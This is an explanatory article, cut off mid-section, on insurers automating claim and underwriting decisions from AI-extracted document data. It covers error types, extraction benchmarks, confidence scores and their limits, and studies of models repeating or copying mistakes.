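# Automated insurance decisions on AI-extracted data: when confidence is high enough to act without human review

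## How insurers turn documents into decisions

To make a claim, customers send their insurer invoices, receipts, doctors' letters and claim forms. To buy a policy, they send an application form and, for life insurance, often their medical history. Traditionally a clerk read each document, typed the important parts into a computer system and passed the case to someone with the authority to pay, refuse or make an offer. Software now does much of that reading, and in some cases it also makes the decision. A model extracts values from the document, the software applies the insurer's rules to them, and the insurer pays without anyone having looked at the document.

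The industry calls handling a case from document to decision without human involvement straight-through processing. A pet owner who submits a vet's bill can be paid the same day, and the insurer saves a claims handler's time. But the software that reads the documents makes mistakes, and an unreviewed mistake can lead to a wrong payment or refusal. Many systems therefore give each extracted value a confidence score, meant to estimate how likely the value is to be correct, and send the case to a person when a score falls below a threshold. This only works if the scores are reliable and the threshold is well chosen.

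### An outpatient claim, step by step

Suppose a woman with an international health policy falls ill while travelling and pays 184 dollars to see a doctor. To claim the money back from her insurer, she uploads a photo of the invoice with a claim form. The insurer needs eight values from these documents.

| Field | Value | What the insurer uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Anna Lindqvist | Is this person insured? |
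| Policy number | HX-204518 | Which contract applies? |
| Date of service | 12 March 2026 | Was the policy in force that day? |
| Provider | Lakeside Family Clinic | Is this a real and recognised clinic? |
| Diagnosis code | J20.9 (acute bronchitis) | Does the policy exclude the condition? |
| Procedure code | 99203 (office visit, new patient) | Does the policy cover the treatment? |
| Amount | 184.00 | How much is there to reimburse? |
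| Currency | USD | At what exchange rate? |

Turning the contents of a document into named values like these is extraction, and each named value is a field.

Before extracting any data, the software has to identify the documents it has received. One upload may contain the form, the invoice, a card receipt and a referral letter photographed upside down. The software splits the file into documents and labels each by type, because the relevant amount is on the invoice, not on the pharmacy receipt behind it. Commercial insurers face the same problem. *Insurance Document Automation*, a guide from V7 Labs, which sells such software, describes broker emails that contain five documents in three formats.

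Next, the system reads the document. The older method, optical character recognition (OCR), converts an image of a page into plain text. Another model then has to work out which string of characters, such as "184.00", is the amount billed. Earlier extraction models learned the layout of particular templates, and V7 Labs says that a model trained on ten brokers' templates will often fail almost entirely on an eleventh. Language models handle unfamiliar layouts better because they use the surrounding words. A vision-language model extracts the fields directly from the page image, using tables and layout as well as words. But V7 Labs, which sells this technology, acknowledges that these models sometimes return a plausible value that appears nowhere in the document.

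Most confidence scores arise when software reads and sorts the documents. An OCR engine can score each character or word, an extraction model can score each field, and the sorting software can score the label it gives each document. These scores measure different things. An OCR engine may read "184.00" correctly and give it a high score, while the field is still wrong because 184.00 was the subtotal before a discount. To act on a score, an insurer sets a threshold, and values that score at or above it pass without human review.

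The software can also check the values against each other and against the insurer's own records. For example, it can check whether the policy number exists and belongs to the claimant, and whether the lines on the invoice add up to the total. *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, which the German insurer Allianz last updated in March 2026, describes a similar sequence for simple claims. OCR extracts the information from an uploaded invoice, AI models validate key fields such as the invoice date and policy number and compare them with policy data, and uncertain cases go to human experts. These checks catch some errors but not others. A policy number with one wrong digit will probably match no policy or another customer's. But if the software reads 184 as 784 on an invoice with only one line, the insurer has no record to compare it with.

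The system then applies the policy rules to the extracted values. Suppose the policy has a deductible of 50 dollars (the amount the customer pays first) and covers 80% of the rest. The insurer owes (184 − 50) × 0.8 = 107.20 dollars. Unless the case has already been diverted from automatic processing, the system approves and pays that amount.

The gate is the full rule that determines whether a case is acted on automatically or sent to a person. It usually combines thresholds with other conditions, such as a cap on the amount or a requirement that a person approve every refusal. A person may correct one doubtful field and return the case to the automatic process, resolve a failed check, take over a claim that is too large or looks suspicious, or approve the final payment. "Human in the loop" can describe any of these, even when the person checks only a single highlighted date and doesn't review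 the rest of the claim.

### A life insurance application

In the other case, a 52-year-old man applies for life insurance, and his doctor sends the insurer 90 pages of medical records. The insurer then underwrites the application, which means deciding whether to insure him and on what terms. The steps come in the same order, but nearly all of them are harder.

Unlike an invoice, which has a box for the total, a medical record has no fixed place for a diagnosis such as heart disease. The same diagnosis may appear in eleven places with different dates, first as suspected and later as ruled out, and the most important line may be in a hospital letter from twelve years ago. The absence of a diagnosis is also information, but the extracted field is empty both when the records contain no heart disease and when the model missed the page that mentions it. Unless the system also tracks which pages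 it covered, the output is the same in both cases.

The application also has different possible outcomes: an offer at the standard price, an offer at a higher premium or with exclusions, or no offer. A wrong payment on the bronchitis claim costs somebody a few hundred dollars once, but a policy issued on the wrong terms can stay in force for decades, and the error may be discovered only when the family makes a claim.

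### The reading, the rule and the decision

People who discuss "claims automation" often conflate extraction, the rule or model that uses the extracted data, and the decision itself. In the outpatient claim, extraction yields $184.00, the rule turns it into $107.20, and the decision is the insurer's commitment to pay that sum. Any of the three can go wrong while the others work correctly. If extraction misreads the amount as $784, the rule correctly computes $587.20 and the insurer overpays by $480. If extraction reads every field correctly but the rule applies last year's deductible, the payment is wrong even though every confidence score was justified, because a field's confidence score covers only the reading of that field.

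The middle step is sometimes the hard one. Kranthi Nekkalapu, who runs the AI practice at the Australian insurer Suncorp, gives an example in iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process*: a storm knocks a tree onto a retaining wall, the wall damages a pipe, and the water ruins the carpets in a garage. Coverage depends on whether the cause of loss was the storm, the tree or the leak. Software could extract every fact in the file correctly without settling that question. Nekkalapu says Suncorp's agents (AI programs that each carry out a task in a workflow) handle such cases "with 99 percent accuracy", but the article includes no test set, definition of a correct answer or outside check.

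*Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (Mo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) also concerns the middle step and gives readers more to inspect. The researchers worked with about 2.0 million vehicle warranty claims, in which technicians had recorded the customer's complaint, the cause of the fault and the repair. They trained a fairly small open model (8 billion parameters) to predict the repair from the complaint and the cause, so that a claims adjuster could approve the claim faster. The model does not read invoice amounts or decide whether to pay.

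On 200 cases that people had verified, all of the trained model's outputs had the required format, and human graders judged 81.5% of them a close match to the repair on record. A general-purpose model with formatting instructions but no training on the claims used the required format in 86.5% of cases, and graders accepted 62.1% of its usable answers. The trained model did clearly better, but 37 of its 200 outputs fell short of the graders' standard, and no format check would have caught them. Vague or garbled technicians' notes explain some of these failures, as the share of close matches rose to 92.0% on a cleaner subset. When Mo and colleagues had another language model grade 1,500 test cases, it rated only 81 of them (about 5%) below the standard, compared with 18.5% for the human graders. The comparison is rough because the cases differ, but it is a reason to ask who did the grading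 whenever a company quotes an accuracy figure.

### What insurers automate in 2025 and 2026

The clearest examples are small, frequent claims. At Allianz, fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of German pet insurance claims in 2025, and simple claims were paid within a few hours. Lemonade, an American insurer that sells mainly through its app, automated roughly 55% of its claims from start to finish as of 31 December 2025, according to its *2025 Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. In the same passage, Lemonade reports that its bot takes 96% of first reports of a loss without human help. That figure covers only intake, and many of those claims then go to a person because the bot lacks the authority to settle them or has flagged a concern.

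The Chinese insurer Ping An publishes the highest figures. Its *Technology Enablement as a Core Engine of Service Innovation* reports that in 2025 the company settled 70% of personal injury claims automatically, some in as little as 51 seconds, and underwrote 94% of life policies within seconds. It also settled 59% of life insurance claims through a "quick claim" service that promises a one-minute review, though people may still be involved in that review. Ping An does not say how many of the life insurance applications came with medical records, so the 94% figure does not show that software can handle the 90-page medical file.

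In November 2025, Aviva announced a generative AI tool that condenses the reports British family doctors send to life insurers, some of them over 90 pages long (Aviva, 2025). Aviva's underwriters read the summary and make the final decision, so no decision passes without human review. The company had tested the tool for eighteen months and run 1,000 cases through it. Aviva later extended it to critical illness cover and, according to Insurtech Insights' *Aviva enhances protection offering with AI-driven critical illness underwriting tool*, says it cuts review time by around 50% per case. The remaining risk is that an underwriter who works from a summary may never see a detail it left out.

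A fast process can still end with a human decision. In July 2025 Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to handle claims under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Seven AI agents check coverage, the weather, signs of fraud and the amount due, and processing time fell from around seven days to less than one. Coverager's *Allianz introduces agentic AI to speed up food spoilage claims* and the trade outlet Insurance News both report that a human makes the final payment decision, and Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* puts the time from filing to that final review at under five minutes. If a human does decide each payment, Nemo is not straight-through processing. Allianz's later account mentions people only for potential rejections, which go to experienced claims handlers, and it is unclear whether the company has since dropped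 the human approval of payments or just didn't mention it.

Outsiders most need these figures to show how many automated decisions are refusals, but they rarely do. An insurer that automates only payments mostly risks its own money, whereas automating refusals puts some of the risk on customers, and in some places the law limits what an insurer may refuse automatically. Allianz's figures for German pet claims, Ping An's claims figures and Lemonade's 55% do not separate payments from refusals. Suncorp had automated only parts of the process when iTnews reported on it, but Nekkalapu said the company wanted "a human gate" for claims that an agent would reject.

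Surveys suggest that insurers use AI more often to read documents than to make decisions. In one survey of claims operations reported by Insurance Times, 43% of respondents used AI to process documents and 22% used it for settlement and payment. The AI vendor mea Platform commissioned another survey from the research firm ISG. The vendor's September 2026 press release, *Insurers Are Ready to Hand Repeatable Work to AI*, reports that under 1% of the market is fully "AI-native", meaning that AI runs defined processes end to end and people handle the exceptions. In the same survey, 86% of respondents wanted to keep consequential decisions with people. These results are compatible with Allianz's 49.7%, since a company can automate half of one simple product and very little else.

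All the automation rates above are the companies' own. Lemonade's is somewhat more reliable because a false statement in a securities filing has legal consequences, but the auditor's opinion covers the accounts, not the share of claims a bot has closed. Software vendors' figures are less reliable still, and outsiders rarely audit them. V7 Labs puts straight-through processing in commercial insurance at 15% to 30% on average and 60% to 70% for the leaders, but gives no source for either range. Wording can also make a rate look higher than it is. Travel Weekly's *AI is shortening Allianz's insurance claims process* reports that 65% of claims at Allianz Partners, the group's travel insurance arm, are "eligible" for automation, which is the maximum share that could have gone through without a person.

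None of these companies publishes an unreviewed error rate (the share of unchecked decisions that were wrong) alongside its automation rate. Allianz says its managers have dashboards comparing AI outputs with actual claim outcomes, but it does not publish the results. Outside scrutiny is at an early stage. US state regulators are piloting a tool in 12 states to assess how insurers use AI in claims, underwriting and fraud detection, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*.

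## What counts as an extraction error, and how errors add up

To publish its unreviewed error rate, an insurer would first have to decide what counts as an error. If an invoice says "12 Mar 2026" and the software returns 2026-03-12, most people would call that correct. Whether HX204518 is correct for policy number HX-204518 depends on whether the insurer's database ignores hyphens. Every accuracy figure depends on decisions like these, so figures based on different decisions aren't comparable.

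### When two values are the same

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) counts a reading as correct only if it matches the document on everything the field requires: whose value it is, what it measures, the value itself, its unit or currency, the period it applies to, whether it is a charge or a credit, and the place on the page that supports it. By this standard, "184.00" is wrong, even if the digits are right, when the software attaches it to the wrong patient or mistakes dollars for euros. The paper is theoretical and tests no system, so its definitions are the useful part.

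Whether two values match depends on the type of field. Two amounts match if they are equal as decimal numbers, to a number of decimal places fixed before the test, because a tolerance chosen after seeing the errors can hide them. Two policy numbers match if every character is the same after making only the changes the insurer permitted in advance. Two dates match if they name the same day. If either number in a date could be the month, other information, such as the country the invoice comes from, must determine which one is.

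Amounts have the same problem as dates. *From Pixels to Pairs* (Anvari, 2026) reproduces an Indonesian café receipt that prints 25.000 for a lemon tea and 88,000 for the total. The dot and the comma both separate thousands, but software that follows the American convention would read the tea's price as 25. Lonkar therefore stores the printed characters and the converted value separately, so that a reviewer can tell whether the software misread the digits or misinterpreted the punctuation.

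Published tests differ in how strict they are. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) converts dates to one format and ignores extra spaces, but otherwise requires exact equality with a few exceptions, so the text "1,000" does not match the number 1000. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a dropped thousands comma as an example of a change that should not lower the score. Both teams work at LlamaIndex, which sells document-reading software.

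Empty fields need a rule too. For a blank field, ExtractBench counts anything other than an explicit "nothing here" as an error. Lonkar also wants separate labels for missing, illegible and not applicable. These labels would matter to a life insurer, because an applicant who left the smoking question blank needs a different follow-up letter from one whose answer is illegible.

### Six kinds of error

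The outpatient claim for 184 dollars can go wrong in at least six ways.

| Kind of error | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Misread character | The software reads 184.00 as 784.00 | The insurer overpays by 480 dollars |
| Right value, wrong field | The invoice date, 30 March, ends up as the date of service | If cover began on 20 March, the insurer pays for a visit on 12 March that it didn't cover |
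| Missing value | The software skips the last line of the bill | The insurer pays too little |
| Invented value | The clinic left the diagnosis code blank and the model fills in J20.9 | Nobody asks the clinic for the real diagnosis |
| Wrongly split file | Page 2 of the invoice becomes a second invoice with the same total | The insurer may pay twice |
| Wrong interpretation | An American clinic writes 03/04/2026 for 4 March and the software stores 3 April | The insurer checks cover on the wrong day |

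Some extraction errors are easier to catch than others. In Anvari's café receipt, the OCR engine put the price of the tea above the item itself, and the language model then gave several items the price of the next one down. Every number was on the receipt, but adding up the items would have exposed the mistake because they no longer matched the total. In another of Anvari's examples, the date was 7/6/2016 and the OCR engine returned "7/0z018", which a clerk would have questioned. The language model turned it into 7/02/2018, a plausible but wrong date.

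Interpretation is the category where the boundaries are hardest to draw, especially in medical records. If a record says "Father had heart disease" and the software lists heart disease as the applicant's own condition, that is an extraction error under Lonkar's definition, even though it copied the diagnosis correctly, because the value belongs to the wrong person. Charging too much for a correctly recorded family history would be a fault in the underwriting rule.

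### A perfect reading of a false document

All six errors are failures to report what the page shows, whether or not the page is true. Suppose a claimant changes 184.00 to 784.00 in a PDF editor before uploading an invoice. Software that returns 784.00 has read the document correctly, and a confidence score of 0.99 on that field would be justified. The insurer still overpays, just as it would if the software had misread a genuine invoice.

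No extraction score can detect that a claimant altered a document, because the score only estimates whether the extracted data matches the page. The insurer needs other evidence, such as the clinic's own billing records or signs of editing in the file. The score also can't detect honest mistakes, such as a receptionist typing the wrong date or a doctor copying an old diagnosis into a new letter, because the software can only reproduce what is on the page.

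Lonkar distinguishes between the image, the reference answer and the software's output. The image is the evidence, and the reference answer is one person's reading of it, so it can also be wrong. If two annotators disagree about whether a handwritten digit is a 1 or a 7, Lonkar would mark the field as ambiguous and check whether the software returns no answer.

If the lines of an invoice don't add up to the total, the software may have misread a number, or the invoice itself may be wrong. A language model that changes the total without flagging it has made an extraction error, even if the new figure is what the clinic should have charged. It has also removed a sign of carelessness or tampering.

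### Why a good average can hide bad amounts

OCR developers often report the share of characters their software gets wrong. Suppose an invoice contains 1,200 characters and the software misreads one digit, turning 184.00 into 784.00. Its character accuracy is above 99.9%, the same as if it had misread one letter of a street name, but the insurer pays the wrong amount.

More elaborate measures of similarity have the same weakness. Doulcet and colleagues describe a page on which Mistral OCR 4.1, a commercial reader, invented a table of percentages. That output scored 98.6 out of 100 on an earlier LlamaIndex measure, the same as an output that preserved the page's content. On a new measure that weighs errors by severity, the output with the invented table scored 58.7 and the other scored 100.

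Averaging over fields instead of characters helps less than one might expect. Lonkar proves that under any weighted average, one system can score higher than another while doing worse on what matters most. On the outpatient claim's eight fields, a system that always gets seven right and always gets the amount wrong averages 87.5%. A system that gets each field right 85% of the time scores lower but is clearly better for paying claims.

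Insurers therefore need to identify their critical fields, the ones whose errors can change the decision or the amount paid. Lonkar grades fields from cosmetic to legally critical, and the grade depends on how the field is used. A date may matter little in a search index but be decisive when it sets a filing deadline. The severity grades in ParseBench-2 reflect Doulcet and colleagues' own judgment of what matters to a general reader. They treat swapped days and months, wrong digits, changed units and invented sentences as critical, which suits insurers well enough. They treat lost brackets in running text as minor, but on a clinic's statement of account where brackets mark a refund, losing them makes the refund look like a charge.

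Once the critical fields are known, Lonkar's acceptance test prevents a good average from making up for errors in them. A system passes only if its average reaches a minimum and its error rate stays below a preset limit for each critical property, including amounts, identifiers and currencies. The formula scores each test 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure and multiplies the scores, so a single failure makes the product zero. Because a small sample can contain no errors by luck, the test also compares the limit with the highest error rate that is plausible given the sample.

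### From fields to whole claims

A claim is free of extraction errors only if every field is correct. If a claim has eight fields, each field is right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, then about 92% of claims (0.99⁸) have no errors and about one in 13 has at least one. For 99% of claims to have no errors, each field would have to be right about 99.87% of the time.

Long files are much more likely to contain an error. If a file takes 100 steps and each is 99% accurate, only about 37% of files will have no errors. Getting 99% of files right would require an error rate of roughly one in 10,000 steps. A 90-page medical file can easily involve 100 steps, because the software has to decide at every page whether a new document begins there.

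Tests of this splitting task show how errors compound. In *Large Language Models for Page Stream Segmentation*, Heidenreich, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) used artificial bundles of about 30 pages each, drawn from tobacco industry archives. XGBoost, an older statistical method, scored 0.83 out of 1 on individual page decisions but split only 7% of the bundles perfectly. The best model, a language model named Mistral-7B that the team trained for the task, split 80% perfectly.

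The team, then at Roots Automation, also described its own collection of insurance files. These average five pages, and 56% contain a single document, whereas the public bundles almost never do. A model trained on the public bundles may therefore see few examples of files that should not be split.

In a later study the group used 7,500 real insurance files containing medical records, police reports and legal contracts. Heidenreich reports that when the team required 98% of the automatically split files to be perfect, Mistral-7B could handle about 40% of the volume and XGBoost about 10%. Fax headers were a recurring difficulty. In one example, the fax machine had stamped "Page 005" above the printed "Page 1" on a document's first page, and XGBoost attached the page to the previous document. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the files are private, but the files are much closer to an insurer's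 post than tobacco archives are.

#### When errors cluster

Errors are rarely independent. A blurred photo makes every field on it harder to read, and a crooked scan is usually followed by another crooked scan. For this reason, Heidenreich calls the calculation that assumes independence the optimist's view. But if average accuracy stays at 99%, clustering increases the share of files with no errors, because the errors are concentrated in fewer files.

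As a made-up example, suppose nine files in ten are easy, with an error rate of 0.2% per step, and one in ten is hard, with an error rate of 8.2%. The average error rate per step is still 1%.

| | Independent errors | Errors cluster in hard files |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with 8 fields, all correct | 92% | 94% |
| Files with 100 steps, all correct | 37% | 74% |

The improvement is small for short claims and large for long files. In the extreme case where all errors on eight-field claims fell on the same 1% of claims, the other 99% would have no errors.

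Heidenreich's warning does hold for the hard claims. In the example, about half of the hard eight-field claims contain an error, whereas an assumed accuracy of 99% per field would imply only 8%. Hard claims are a tenth of the total but account for more than three-quarters of the claims with errors. An insurer that could recognise the hard claims and send them to a person would remove most of its errors with little extra work.

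#### When an error can't change the decision

Many errors also make no difference to the outcome. Suppose the policy covers any office visit at any clinic, and the insurer checks the claimant's name and policy number against its records. A misspelled clinic name or a procedure code for the wrong kind of office visit then doesn't affect the decision, and a wrong claimant name or policy number will usually send the claim to a person for review. That leaves the date, diagnosis, amount and currency as the critical fields. If each is extracted correctly 99% of the time, about 96% of claims have no error that could affect the payment unnoticed.

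Even that count is too high, since reading 12 March as 13 March matters only if cover started or ended in between. But how much lower it should be depends on the product. Under a policy that pays a fixed sum for each type of treatment, the procedure code determines the entire payment.

### Error rates in 2026

ExtractBench is the most useful recent test of field extraction on business documents. Zhang and colleagues ran 14 systems in June and July 2026 on 370 documents of 67 types, totaling 4,869 pages. The scores below combine the share of expected values a system returned with the share of its returned values that were right. For documents without lists, the score is the percentage of fields the system got right.

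| System | All | Up to 10 pages | Over 50 pages | Scanned | Handwriting | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 95.6 | 96.6 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 93.8 | 92.6 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 78.9 | 93.4 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 90.4 | 94.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 92.3 | 90.3 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 90.1 | 88.1 | 74.2 | 74.7 | 95.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.8 | 87.9 | 27.9 | 71.1 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

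If 96.6% were the accuracy of each field on the outpatient claim, and the errors were independent, only 76% of claims would have no extraction errors. That is far below the 99% in the earlier calculation, and even further below what a long file would need.

The exact figures may be too high or too low. LlamaIndex built the test, and its own product ranked first. For many of the real documents, the reference answers began as values that several extraction systems agreed on, so a mistake they all shared could count as correct. But a system that returned nothing scored zero for the document. Gemini returned nothing for 43 of the 370 documents and Claude Code for 34, often because the list of requested fields was too long. An insurer would notice an empty result and pass the case to a person, but a missing line on a hospital bill is harder to notice. On long documents, Gemini mostly left records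 out. About 84% of the values it returned were right, but it returned only about a quarter of what it should have.

The best system also had trouble locating the words that supported its answers, scoring only 46.4% when both the value and its exact position had to be right. That is well short of what Lonkar's definition requires, since it counts the supporting evidence as part of a correct reading.

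Few of the documents resemble the mail an insurer receives. The closest are 27 valuation reports for written-off cars, on which several systems scored about 98%, and the payment statements in a group of only 15 healthcare documents. Most of the scanned forms come from the Texas oil and gas regulator. They represent old, dense or handwritten forms fairly well, but the collection has no category for doctors' letters, which account for much of the difficulty in underwriting.

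ParseBench-2 measures how well software reproduces whole pages. Doulcet and colleagues compared 44 configurations on 4,317 pages, and LlamaIndex's parser again came first, with 90.1 out of 100. The best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 85.7. These scores aren't error rates, because a single critical error should lower a page's score by at least ten points, however long the page is. Forms were harder than most other material, and LlamaIndex's parser scored 81.8 on them. The set also includes 412 pages of insurance rate tables, but these are regulatory filings by insurers and look nothing like claims.

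Anvari's test is closer to reading a phone photo of a receipt, though the models are small and no longer recent. On 347 scanned receipts with text from an OCR engine, Qwen2.5-7B found the right field 99% of the time but returned exactly the right value 57% of the time. Much of the gap comes from the strict matching rule and the model. Given a clean transcription instead of OCR output, the same model still matched only 69% of values exactly, and most of the words in its wrong answers were right. The drop from 69% to 57% is a better indication of how much poor OCR reduces accuracy. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the exact-match rate on OCR text to 67%.

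People make mistakes too, and the rate depends heavily on the task. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from 93 older papers. When one person typed values from a form, about 0.29% of fields were wrong. When two people entered the same data and resolved the differences, about 0.14% were. When people had to find the values in medical records, the error rate was about 6.6%. At 0.29% per field, nearly 98% of eight-field claims would have no errors, so a careful typist still looks better than the best ExtractBench score on short documents. People set a much lower standard on a 90-page medical file. These figures come from clinical research, not insurance. For a fair comparison, an insurer would have to give its clerks and its software the same documents and score both by the same rules.

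## Where confidence scores come from and what they can detect

Even the best system in ExtractBench got about 3% of fields wrong on short documents. An insurer can tolerate that error rate if it knows which fields are wrong, and confidence scores are meant to identify them. These scores come from at least eight sources, and each detects some errors but misses others.

### How well a score separates right from wrong

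Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct values above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score with no information gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.0.

Suppose two systems each read the amounts on six invoices and get four right and two wrong.

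| | Scores of correct amounts | Scores of wrong amounts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.80 | 0.96, 0.60 | 0.75 |
| System B | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.75 |

Pairing each of the four correct amounts with each of the two wrong ones gives eight pairs, and in both systems the correct amount scores higher in six. But at a threshold of 0.95, System A passes four amounts, one of them wrong, while System B passes three, all correct. AUROC is good for comparing signals, but an insurer can't use it to work out how many errors will pass a given threshold. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. The insurer therefore can't use it to check whether amounts scored 0.95 are correct 95% of the time.

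### Scores from the characters and the model

An OCR engine typically bases its scores on how well each character image fits the possible characters. The scores come with the engine's output, but if a vision-language model reads the page image directly, the insurer has to run OCR separately to get them. Low scores point to blurred photos, faint faxes and bad handwriting, so they are good at catching errors such as a 184 misread as 784. They can't catch a legible value put in the wrong field. A value the model invented has no characters on the page to score, but software can check whether each extracted value appears in the OCR text. If one doesn't, the model either invented it or changed its format, as when "12 Mar 2026" becomes 2026-03-12.

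A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. If it writes 184.00 as three tokens with probabilities of 0.70, 0.99 and 0.99, software can use the average, 0.89, or the minimum, 0.70, as the confidence score. The minimum can be more informative for an amount, because one wrong digit makes the whole amount wrong. To calculate either score, the insurer needs an interface that exposes the token probabilities. According to *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026), Anthropic's models and certain reasoning models from OpenAI and Google do not expose them.

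Token probabilities can show that the model had two plausible digits to choose from. But they measure how predictable the text is, which depends only partly on what the page shows. If OCR has already turned 184 into 784, the model will copy 784 with a probability near 1. A correct date can also score low because the probability is split among several ways of writing it.

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100 with each extracted value. This can be done with any model, and it can catch a value that obviously doesn't fit the document. But the model generates the number as text, and sometimes it doesn't give a usable one. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) asked a small OpenAI model for its confidence on 50 hard science questions, and only 39 responses contained a usable number.

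Goh and Mueller, who work at the software company Cleanlab, use a verifier model instead. Their method, CONSTRUCT, sends the verifier the document and the finished extraction five times with different instructions. Depending on the instructions, the verifier scores the whole document, scores each field, or lists suspicious fields, which get a score of 0.1 while the rest get 0.9. The software averages the results for each field.

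CONSTRUCT also scores the whole document by taking the harmonic mean of the field scores, which one low score pulls down sharply. If seven fields score 0.99 and the amount scores 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.88 but the harmonic mean is 0.47. Goh and Mueller report that CONSTRUCT finds errors better than existing techniques on four sets of documents. One set consists of insurance claims, but they wrote those claims themselves. They say they aim to detect errors, not to produce calibrated probabilities.

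### Why repeated runs miss repeated mistakes

Language models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so an insurer can run the same extraction ten times and use the share of runs that agree as a confidence score. This costs ten times as much as a single run but requires no special access to the model. If a scrawled digit could be a 1 or a 7, the runs may disagree, and the insurer can send the field to a person.

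Scoring confidence by how often repeated runs agree fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Suppose an invoice has a subtotal of 230.00 in bold above a total of 184.00 in ordinary type, and the model takes the bold figure as the total. If all ten runs return 230.00, the score is a perfect 1.0.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They gave trivia and science questions to four open models and counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if 15 more samples all had the same meaning. A detector that measures variation between samples had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the other errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones, so at its worst it usually rated wrong answers as more reliable than correct ones. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary between runs but about as many self-consistent ones. If that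 continues, repeated runs will catch a smaller share of errors as models get larger.

Ding's results are also discouraging. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered each of a set of hard multiple-choice science questions 50 times, and on 77% of the questions it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. Its most common answer was wrong on 48% of those questions, compared with 52% of all the questions, so requiring 80% agreement barely reduced errors. The requirement helped more with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, lowering the error rate from 42% to 28%.

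Both studies tested knowledge and reasoning rather than document reading, and the models they tested are no longer current. Self-consistent errors may be rarer when models read documents. But a layout that misleads the model in the same way each time is enough to cause the bold subtotal error, even without a gap in the model's knowledge.

#### Agreement between different models

A second model helps if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement between models that were both wrong on a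 legal test. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on that test, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. On the questions where one model made a self-consistent error, a larger model from another company consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This is probably because their models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Two wrong models often pick the same answer when there are only three wrong options, but a misread amount could be almost any number. Agreement on an amount such as 184.00 is therefore better evidence of a correct answer than agreement on a multiple-choice option, unless something on the page leads both models to the same wrong figure.

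An insurer can also send disagreements between models to a person instead of settling them by vote. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so a reviewer could choose a correct answer that a vote would have rejected.

### When a consistency check passes a wrong amount

Checks against rules and arithmetic, such as adding up the lines of an invoice, don't require access to a model. Some numbers are designed to be checked this way. For example, the ten-digit identifier of an American clinic ends in a digit computed from the other nine, so a single misread digit always breaks the rule. But these checks can't detect an error that still satisfies the rules, such as a wrong but possible date.

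Comparing two values also assumes that the software read them independently. Cheques are a good test because they state the amount twice, in figures and in words, and a mismatch can indicate fraud or a processing error. In *CARLAR Influence*, Choi, Paul and Singh (2026) of the bank BNY had GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 124 cheques on which the two amounts differ. GPT-4.1 returned equal amounts for 9.7% of them and Claude for 4.0%. In each of these cases the model misread at least one amount, and comparing the two would have missed the error. On 598 Indian cheques with differing amounts, the rates were 4% to 6%.

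The researchers then blacked out the figures, asked the models for them anyway, and compared each answer with the amount in words from the full image. The two matched on 71.0% of the 124 cheques for GPT-4.1 and 52.4% for Claude. Choi and colleagues warn that a match doesn't prove that the model copied one amount from the other. But independent misreadings would rarely match that often.

On a wider set of 243 cheques, GPT-4.1's stated confidence in the figures averaged 95 out of 100 when the two amounts came out equal and 84 overall. Passing only figures with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 lowered accuracy from 67.9% to 63.5%, which means that the figures held back were right about 94% of the time. Part of this may be an artefact, because 119 of these cheques had no recorded value for one of the amounts, and the researchers counted both blank amounts and missing confidence scores as zero.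 Still, in a separate run on the same cheques, applying a threshold of 0.9 to OCR scores from Microsoft's Azure raised accuracy from 92.2% to 98.6% and passed 58% of the figures. Choi and colleagues did not test whether OCR scores catch the falsely matching amounts.

There is no easy fix. Reading each amount from its own crop of the image reduced the share of equal amounts from 5.3% to 2.9% for GPT-4.1, but only from 5.8% to 5.3% for Claude. Giving GPT-4.1 ten worked examples raised the share of cheques with both amounts right from 64.6% to 73.7%, but it also raised the share with equal amounts from 2.9% to 9.5%. An insurer that looked only at accuracy would see an improvement and miss that the check had become weaker.

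Choi and colleagues expect similar behaviour on invoices and medical records but have not tested them. If a model reads the lines and the total of an invoice together, a matching sum is weaker evidence that it read them correctly than it seems.

### ExtractConf: two readings and forty signals

The position of a value on the page is another signal. OCR engines can report the coordinates of each word, so software can check that the date of service came from the line with that label, not from the corner where the clinic printed the invoice date. This catches correctly read values assigned to the wrong field, but not a misread digit in the right place.

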